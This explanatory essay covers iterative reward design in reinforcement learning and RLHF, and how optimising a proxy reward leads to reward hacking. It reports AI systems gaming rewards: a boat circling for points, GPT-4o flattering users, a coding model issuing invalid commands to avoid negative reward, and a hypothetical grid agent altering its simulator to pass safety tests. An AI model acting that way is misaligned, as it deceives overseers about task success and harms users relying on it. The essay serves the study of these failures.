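# Learning an unknown reward function by trial, and the over-optimisation that follows

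## What does it mean to discover a reward function by trial?

In reinforcement learning, developers supply a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a numerical score to an AI system's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to maximise that score. The rules of chess settle what to reward, but in most other work nobody can write down everything they want. Developers therefore start with a provisional reward function, train the system on it, look at the result and change the rule. Over several rounds, they find out which rule produces the behaviour they want.

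OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a small example of a provisional rule going wrong. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark on that basis. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

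The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action given what it has seen so far. Training changes the policy while the reward function stays fixed. The *true objective* is what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. In this case, it was to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game score was a *proxy*, the reward function optimised in place of the true objective. Circling in the lagoon was *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well on the proxy in a way the designer did not intend. The algorithm worked correctly, since its only task was to find a policy with a high score.

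*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective begins to fall. Some researchers, including Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the term interchangeably with *reward hacking*, but it helps to distinguish them because reward hacking is a kind of behaviour and over-optimisation is a stretch of training. In the boat example, a clumsy boat that learns to hit more targets along the route probably also gets further round the course, so its score and its racing would improve together at first. The reward hacking in the lagoon would come later. The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to ...", which grew out of a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart.

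### The loop

*Iterative reward design* is the usual name for the whole procedure. Someone proposes a reward function, trains a policy on it, observes what the policy does, judges whether that is what they wanted, and revises the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) follows one turn of this loop in Eureka, a system in which a language model proposes and revises the reward functions. The task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions in code, and all eight passed a check before training. Eureka then trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model a record of how its components (reaching, pressing, centring) had changed during training, and the language model wrote a revised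 version.

Eight candidates from one author, for one simple task, ended up anywhere between nearly solved and total failure. That is the case for trial. The same paper also states the designer's problem formally, as a search for the reward function R that makes

E[ F( A(R) ) ]

as large as possible, where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces when it trains on R, F is a score for how good that policy is, and E is the average over the randomness of training. The formula grades a reward by the policy that comes out of it, and how much reward that policy collected does not enter. It also shows a weak spot, since the loop can be no better than F. If OpenAI's researchers had used the game score as F, the loop would have accepted the lagoon as a triumph. They had to look at the boat.

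### Learning the reward from comparisons

With a hand-written reward, a person revises the code. A second form of the loop replaces the code with a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human judgements to predict how good an output is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which was better. A network learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for backflips by hand, but people only needed to recognise a good one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns,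 from how to achieve it, which the policy learns.

The procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, when it is applied to language models. It starts from a *base policy*, the language model before anyone optimises it against the proxy.

1. The base policy writes several responses to each of many prompts.
2. Human labellers say which responses they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine at a time.
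3. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses score highly on the reward model.

Step 3 needs a way to turn "this one is better" into numbers, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

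Suppose the reward model gives one summary a 2 and another a 1. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that labellers will prefer the first summary 73 per cent of the time. If they prefer it 90 per cent of the time, training widens the difference to about 2.2, where the formula gives 90 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

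The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would yield the same 73 per cent. A reward model trained in this way can therefore rank responses, but its raw score has no zero point and no threshold at which a response becomes good enough. The formula also assumes that human error fades when one response is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and built in a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

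### Distance from the base policy

Step 4 usually includes a limit on how far the policy moves from the base policy. The reward model was trained only on the sort of text that the base policy writes, so its scores become less meaningful as the policy moves away from that. Developers measure this movement with *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They divide each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the base policy, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the results over the outputs that the trained policy produces.

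Take a model that can answer only yes or no. The base policy gives each answer half the time, and after training the model answers yes 90 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

in units called nats. Identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the base policy had answered yes only 1 per cent of the time, the same trained policy would be 3.8 nats away, because making a rare output common counts for far more than tilting an even choice. For a sense of scale, drawing 1,000 responses from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score, a method called best-of-n sampling, amounts to about 6 nats.

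Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the brake by training on a modified reward:

reward-model score − β × log(probability under trained policy / probability under base policy)

The number β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the original model. When a model was trained for cheerful prose without this penalty, its output collapsed into strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which scored well. InstructGPT's developers used the same kind of penalty, saying it was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

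It is hard to measure how far over-optimisation lowers the true score, because human judgements are expensive and an accurate curve needs many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model, the *gold reward model*. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, and could then measure both the proxy and gold scores at every distance from the base policy. Much of the quantitative evidence about over-optimisation comes from set-ups like this, in which the "true" objective is itself a neural network.

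Direct preference optimisation, a popular relative of RLHF, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But it does not remove the problem, as Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall with this method.

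### Who notices a wrong reward, and when

The people who chose the hand-written reward for the boat race also watched the trained agent, so they could find the error after one training run.

The people who supply the judgements for a learned reward are different from the people who could act on them, and errors can arise between the two groups. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time for the articles and 96 per cent for the posts. The researchers then compared the summaries with the source texts and found that the model had mostly learned to copy, with 98 per cent of the sentences in its news summaries taken whole from the article. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Labellers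 could hardly have reported the copying as an error, because their own preferences had produced it.

In another of the team's runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The labellers kept rating this text low, which rewarded the model for it because the sign was reversed, and they could not stop the run. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

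In RLHF, revising the reward model means collecting new comparisons of what the current policy writes and retraining the model on them. Doing this in rounds is called *iterated RLHF*. An early experiment by Christiano and colleagues showed its value. When they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless identical rallies.

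In a third form of the loop, users' reactions to a product become the training signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They then trained models with different weights on that prediction and tested them on live users. The model with the heaviest weight drew 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline. It also said goodbye too often, in some conversations at every turn, because users tend to leave a heart when a chat is ending. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. The team found this by reading the replies, since the heart count did not show it.

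This kind of error reaches the public before anyone corrects it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that, among other changes, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. Pre-launch tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

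The cycle can also be much faster than that. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor described a system that turns its users' responses into reward and ships a new version of its model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they used to discard training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to avoid negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Such a change, which removes one observed way of exploiting a reward or test, is a *patch*. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make hacks harder to get away with, so that each attempt works like a bug report. That holds where the hack annoys people, but not for the farewells, which Meta's users rewarded.

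### A wrong reward and an unlearnable one

When a trained policy disappoints, the reward may be at fault in two ways, which call for opposite remedies. It may fail to match what the designer wants, as the boat's score did, or it may match but be too hard to learn from. For example, a robot that receives one point for completing a task and nothing otherwise has a reward that matches the designer's wishes exactly. But if its early, nearly random movements never complete the task, every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

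Christiano and colleagues ran into the second problem with Enduro, a driving game that rewards overtaking. Random play seldom passes another car, and an agent trained on the game's real score learned badly. Human comparisons gave a less exact reward, but an agent trained on them did better because people tended to favour any progress towards passing a car.

Designers often do the same thing on purpose by adding points for partial progress, which is called shaping. Shaping makes learning easier, but it also adds a way for the reward to be wrong, since a policy may collect the partial points and never finish. The targets in CoastRunners worked much like this. A reward only for crossing the finishing line would have ruled out circling in the lagoon for points, but it might have left the boat drifting near the start. The proxy score helps to distinguish a wrong reward from a failure to learn.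 A high score with bad behaviour points to a wrong reward. If the score stays low, the problem is more likely in the learning, and a designer who responds by rewriting the goal may spoil a correct reward.

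## Why can the objective not be stated in full beforehand?

Designers would not need trial and error if they could write down the true objective at the start. Some wrong rewards come from carelessness, which more thought would fix, but designers also face three other obstacles. They may know what they want but be unable to put it into words. They may need to see some results before they can decide what they want. Or their wishes may be settled and clear but too numerous to communicate. The evidence for these obstacles comes from contract law, psychology and information theory, and its quality is uneven.

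### The gaps in any contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract with a worker. A *complete contingent contract* would set the payment for every action in every possible state of the world and align the worker's interests perfectly with the employer's. In practice, people rarely manage to write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

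Economists' explanations for gaps in contracts carry over to rewards fairly well. The parties cannot imagine every situation, and imagining more of them takes time, so at some point they stop. Some things that matter are too vague for a court to check, just as there are some rewards that engineers don't know how to train on. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, much as a designer may plan to revise the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

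Contracts between people work despite their gaps. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from Dario Amodei and colleagues, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. When someone later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in the reward concerns vases. A human porter with the same contract would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably be ashamed. The robot's reward function lacks the *implied terms* that courts and customs add to her contract without either party writing them down.

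Adding a clause about vases, or a general rule against disturbing the room, would not complete the objective, because whether the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, nobody would care about the vase, unless the patients held it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They would rather build systems that can consult those norms as people do.

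Adding a correct clause to an incomplete objective can make the outcome worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores. Good scores are worth having, but teachers paid for them would spend less time on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, designers of a self-driving car may have to hold back the reward for speed if they cannot reliably reward courtesy to other drivers. It is therefore risky to state the easy parts of an objective now and leave the rest for later.

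*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the contract argument to language models. It argues that the reward would have to be right for every pairing of prompt and response, and nobody can generate them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^94 possible responses of only 20 pieces. This number is weak evidence that the reward cannot be stated in full, because a rule as short as "fewer words are better" ranks all of them. The difficulty depends on how complicated the desired ranking is, which the analogy with contracts does not measure. The vase is also a weaker example than it was in 2018, because language models train on a great deal of text about what people mind having broken. That training helps only if the reward does not lead the model to ignore it.

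Leike and colleagues argue that the objective is hard to state because the user often understands the task only implicitly. They propose collecting judgements instead of rules, assuming that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The backflips are a good example. But the method also relies on the judge already having a standard that the judgements can reveal.

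### Standards that move during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners try to say what they wanted from a language model. For each of 100 tweets, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to list up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, with a sentence about each. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks to separate good lists from bad ones. A tool suggested criteria, prompted them to grade individual outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and kept the checks that agreed best with those grades.

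Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, began by marking down any list with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they required only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule against hashtags should mean. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

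Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they can only work out those criteria by grading. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A reward model trained on those grades would have learned a standard the grader no longer held.

One short session with nine experienced developers is limited evidence, and few of them had time for a second round. Their criteria might have settled after another hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria had adapted to the model's outputs and could change again with a different model. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The changes also do not all count equally against a fixed objective. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new error may have disliked such errors all along. The relaxation from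 "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. Either the strict rule had misdescribed what the two participants wanted, or they lowered their standard to suit the model, and a record of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not show which.

Researchers can at least detect a change in people's standards by asking them to grade the same things twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated research ideas in two waves, both of which included the same control ideas. If someone scored the control ideas one point higher the second time, the researchers took a point off that person's second-wave scores for the AI's ideas. Without this correction, an unchanged system could seem to improve because its judges had become more generous.

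### Are preferences discovered or constructed?

Economists and psychologists have long argued about whether people in this position are discovering a standard or creating one. The economist Charles Plott argued for discovery in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), calling his view the *discovered preference hypothesis*. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises it as the view that each person has coherent preferences, which biases can hide when a task is unfamiliar. On this view, people's choices come to reflect these stable preferences with enough incentive and practice. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, holds that people often form their preferences while making a complex or unfamiliar decision, and that how the question is asked affects the preferences they form.

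Slovic's best-known evidence comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips, and 1 in 12 to lose 24;
- 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips, and 10 in 12 to lose 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between them. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent priced the long shot higher, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when setting a price, and give more weight to the odds when choosing. Plott himself, with David Grether, ran experiments designed to discredit the finding as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted. They disappeared in later market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties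 for inconsistency.

People can express very different preferences depending on how they are asked. Slovic reports that when people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied the same choice. Some developers of reward models ask labellers to compare responses and others ask users to rate them one at a time, and these two methods could yield different objectives from the same people.

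Researchers disagree about whether practice removes the inconsistency. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed, but list several experiments in which choices moved towards the rational benchmark with experience. Sugden, who ran such experiments with colleagues, reports that violations often persisted after repeated, paid practice. The results seem open to interpretation, since both sides cite the same 2001 paper by Robin Cubitt and colleagues. *Constructing Stable Preferences* takes a middle view, that preferences often become more stable over time. For example, an inexperienced buyer of a pushchair has to work out how much its weight matters, while an experienced buyer has largely decided.

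If Plott is right, there is a fixed objective to find. Revising a reward is then a kind of measurement, and the error should shrink as people gain experience, though it need not reach zero. In the mathematical model in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), people never learn some of their own tastes, because trying something new has a cost. Their choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would truly prefer. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which participants learned most, but not all, of the values that researchers had assigned them for fictitious goods. So a designer cannot conclude that the true objective has been found just because the labellers have stopped changing their minds.

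If Slovic is right, people form some preferences only when someone asks about them. He quotes a paper he wrote with two colleagues, in which people who design surveys of values work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The formula for iterative reward design included F, a score for how good a trained policy is. On Slovic's view, F is not fixed, because it depends partly on which policies the designer has already seen and on how someone asked the question.

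Each view may hold for different questions. In emails that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people can sometimes say which of two conflicting answers is closer to their real view, but he had also seen cases where they could not. People who had judged the same policy differently depending on whether it was described in lives saved or lives lost were dumbfounded when they learned of it. Labellers probably dislike invented facts before anyone asks them about it, but it is less clear that anyone has a prior view on how often a chatbot should say goodbye.

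### How many bits would a safe objective take?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that even if the designer's wishes are fixed and the designer knows them all, there may be too much to state in full. In their mathematical model, an outcome is a whole course of events, and a policy determines how likely each outcome is.

1. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, which the agent does not know.
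2. The designer supplies a proxy, which may be code or a reward model. It scores only outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by *consequentialist*.
3. The agent learns exactly how its environment works.
4. It then adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an uninformed policy with an uninformed reward function. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best average true reward that such a policy can achieve is the *contemporary value*. An *uninformed reward function*, such as an untrained reward model, also lacks this information, but a very capable agent optimises it. The agent might rearrange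 the world into whatever scores highest, regardless of what people want. The best average true reward achievable this way is the *primordial value*. The researchers assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it, but their theorems do not prove this. They place a safety threshold between the two values and call anything below it catastrophic.

Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold:

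bits needed ≥ (1 / a) × D(s ‖ u)

Here a is *attainability*, the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The safety threshold is s, and u is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability u. The formula gives the minimum number of bits that the designer's message, whether code or preference data, must contain.

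Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. As a numerical example, suppose that 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, that an uninformed policy ends safely 90 per cent of the time, and that the threshold is 80 per cent. Suppose also that each outcome is attainable in one environment out of 1,000.

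Now imagine the outcomes sorted at random into 1,000 groups, of which the environment makes only one reachable. The designer does not know which. The agent will go to whatever the proxy ranks highest in the reachable group, so the proxy needs a safe favourite in about 80 per cent of the groups. A favourite picked blindly is safe 1 per cent of the time. Raising this to 80 per cent takes at least

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.99) ≈ 4.6 bits

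for each group, or about 4,600 bits for all 1,000. (The half standard deviation drops out in this special case.) If the designer sends only a tenth as much, the agent ends safely at most about 16 per cent of the time, far less often than a policy with no information at all.

Still, 4,600 bits is less than 600 bytes. Even if each outcome were attainable in only one environment in a billion, the minimum would be about 575 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of outcomes.

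The terabyte figure looks doubtful. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some safe outcome, not on the length of that outcome's full description. If one outcome in a million were safe, 20 bits would be enough. A terabyte would be needed only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. That is conceivable if the outcomes include every possible stream of sensor readings, since nearly all of those are noise, but a designer could presumably exclude most of the noise with a fairly short rule.

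Theorem 1 excludes such rules because it applies only when the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then give the agent no information about any other blackout. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption a little by sorting outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independent rewards between cells. The formula stays the same except that a becomes the attainability of a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to help much. If similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, and each policy leads to one definite outcome, a cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

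The minimum number of bits depends heavily on the assumption about which outcomes are attainable. If each cell contains 1,000 of the toy outcomes, and each outcome is attainable independently with a probability of one in 1,000, then a cell has at least one attainable outcome 63 per cent of the time, and the minimum falls from 4,600 bits to about 7. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so seven bits might not be enough in practice, but a bound that low is no cause for alarm. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work, so their theorems show how the problem could become unmanageable but don't establish that it does.

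They also assume that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then optimises it fully. They expect that updating the objective over time would make the designer's task easier, and they prove that a suitably restricted agent can do better than an uninformed policy even with a poor proxy.

Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once it is identified, but they think it is impossible to list all the failures in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could have forbidden both changes if they had foreseen them, but otherwise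 might not discover the missing rule until it led to a blackout.

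## What goes wrong when people search for a reward function by trial and error?

Designers who cannot fully state their objective usually try out rewards until one seems to work. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Seven had changed a reward to close a loophole they had seen an agent exploit. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent's performance levelled off too low.

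Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, found the same habit in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications. Eight of the research teams described how they had designed the reward, and all eight had adjusted it by hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

The published rewards had serious faults. For nine of them, Knox and colleagues could work out the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and for a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crashing car the higher total, though one of the seven was for a racing game. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how easily this happens. A car that earns a point for each of four stretches of road and loses a point for crashing ends with 3 points, while a parked car gets 0. The researchers roughly estimate that even the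 strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager.

A low crash penalty can be useful during training, because a car that cannot yet drive may learn never to move if the penalty is high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. But a designer who adjusts the reward only until the car learns to drive has no reason to raise the penalty afterwards.

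Trial and error removes some faults. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the rewards they examined, such as driving in circles for points, and they suspect that the designers had already caught them. A crash penalty that is too low is harder to catch, because the car may still happen to drive safely in testing.

### The reward to learn from and the measure to judge by

The best reward for training an agent may differ from the best measure of its success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the designer's measure *fitness* and the signal the agent learns from *reward*. For a given agent and range of environments, the *optimal reward* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness. The formula for iterative reward design expresses the problem of finding this reward, with fitness as F.

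They tested the idea in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, where an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step it is not hungry. A meal satisfies it for only one step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. It therefore has to walk back and forth between the food and the water, although drinking adds nothing to its fitness directly.

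Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many produced fitter agents than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one subtracted 0.05 points when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. That difference helped the agent learn to go and drink. Some other reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

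There is a good case for tuning a reward that differs from the true objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed reward can partly make up for an agent's limitations. But agents have different limitations, so a reward that helps one may hinder another.

### Reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues call this *reward overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the data it was built on and predicts new data badly. They define a *learning context* as a learning algorithm, its settings and the environment. M is the true measure of performance. A reward r₁ is overfitted to the context D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

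average M in D₁: r₁ scores higher than r₂

average M across all contexts: r₁ scores lower than r₂

The definition is easy to meet because it requires only one such rival. The practical concern is how much the ranking of rewards changes between contexts.

Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps. They built 5,196 reward functions from combinations of nine values between −1 and 1, and trained ten agents on each with the Q-learning algorithm. They then repeated the training with different discount factors, which determine how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and different learning rates, which set the size of each update.

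The four comparisons between rankings gave Kendall's tau values between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposite ones. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two settings rank two rewards in the same order only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Some of that disagreement is less worrying than it looks. Changing the discount factor partly changes the problem, because it changes which behaviour is optimal, and the list of all combinations includes many rewards that no sensible designer would choose. But this doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Changing the learning rate leaves the problem the same, and tau was still only 0.11. The researchers also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written by hand. Five of the six pairings gave tau values between −0.08 and 0.13, and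 the sixth gave 0.25.

In the most extreme case, the same reward function produced 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million under one algorithm (DDQN) and 107 under another (A2C). An extreme picked from many comparisons is partly luck, so Booth and colleagues ran this one 30 more times. The averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

Some rewards still do well when the settings change, even if correlations are low overall. The reward that did best at a discount factor of 0.99 ignored thirst, and it matched or beat the rewards that had ranked first at 0.8 and 0.5. But its score fell from about 98,000 to 54,000 when the learning rate was 0.25 instead of 0.05. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the true measure, one point for each step without hunger, so designers might do well to try that before anything more elaborate.

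Reward overfitting also distorts research. If someone tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses that reward to compare several, the algorithm used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues would allow a designer to use trial and error to tune a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward, or to correct the true reward after the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of the task. Of the 19 driving papers, 13 mixed shaping into the reward. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those closely, and none specified which part of the reward was shaping.

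### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to solve Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They could train as many agents as they had time for, and a chart showed them the true performance of each. Those whose final choice ranked in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

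Sixteen of the 30 (53 per cent) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. This means that an agent that optimised the reward perfectly would have performed worse on the true measure, in at least one layout of food and water, than one that optimised the true measure itself. One participant, P25, gave these values:

- hungry and thirsty: −1
- hungry, not thirsty: 0.3
- not hungry, thirsty: −0.35
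- neither hungry nor thirsty: 1

This looks like a reasonable ranking of the four states. But an agent that stands at the water and drinks on every step is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 points a step. Suppose that the food is nine steps away, which is as far as it can be on the four-by-four grid that most participants used. A successful trip to eat then goes roughly like this:

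1. The agent walks to the food in nine steps, still not thirsty, and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points.
2. It eats until it becomes thirsty, which takes ten steps on average and earns about 10 points.
3. It walks back hungry and thirsty, and loses 9 points.

The trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, whereas drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. The agent also has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again, and otherwise the trip earns even less. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and drink until the episode ends. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found avoids this problem. Like P25, it gives a higher value to being only hungry than to being both hungry and thirsty, but both values are negative, so the agent never gains by waiting at the water.

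P25's mistake was common. In the session recordings, 83 per cent of the experts chose numbers by asking how good each state was. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time, so that a mildly good state the agent can stay in can be worth more than a very good one. One participant noticed the problem, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", but still ended up with a reward function that gave 0.5 for it.

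The true performance was on the screen, but trial and error still did not expose these mistakes, probably because participants saw too few situations. Food and water moved to new random corners for each training run, and participants tried only about four different rewards on average. Of the submitted rewards, 83 per cent were valid when food and water were close together, but only 47 per cent were valid when they were at opposite corners. A designer who happened to see only runs with food and water close together would have noticed nothing wrong. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it.

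They also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards. All 22 had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Those 15 had each abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, P20 abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

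This result is weaker than the one about invalid rewards. Participants only had to do well with their own algorithm and settings, and the researchers left those out of this test. The criterion was also easy to meet, because another reward function had to beat the final choice with only one of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues instead compared average scores across all three, they counted 11 of 24 participants as overfitting.

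The study used one toy world, lasted one hour and recruited mostly students. An experienced engineer with a month to work would probably catch more errors. On the other hand, the participants had only four numbers to choose and could see the true measure of success, advantages that the designer of a household robot lacks. The test of validity was also strict, since a reward that fails it may still train a decent agent if the algorithm never finds the flawed optimum. However, a better algorithm used later might find it.

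### Letting a language model do the searching

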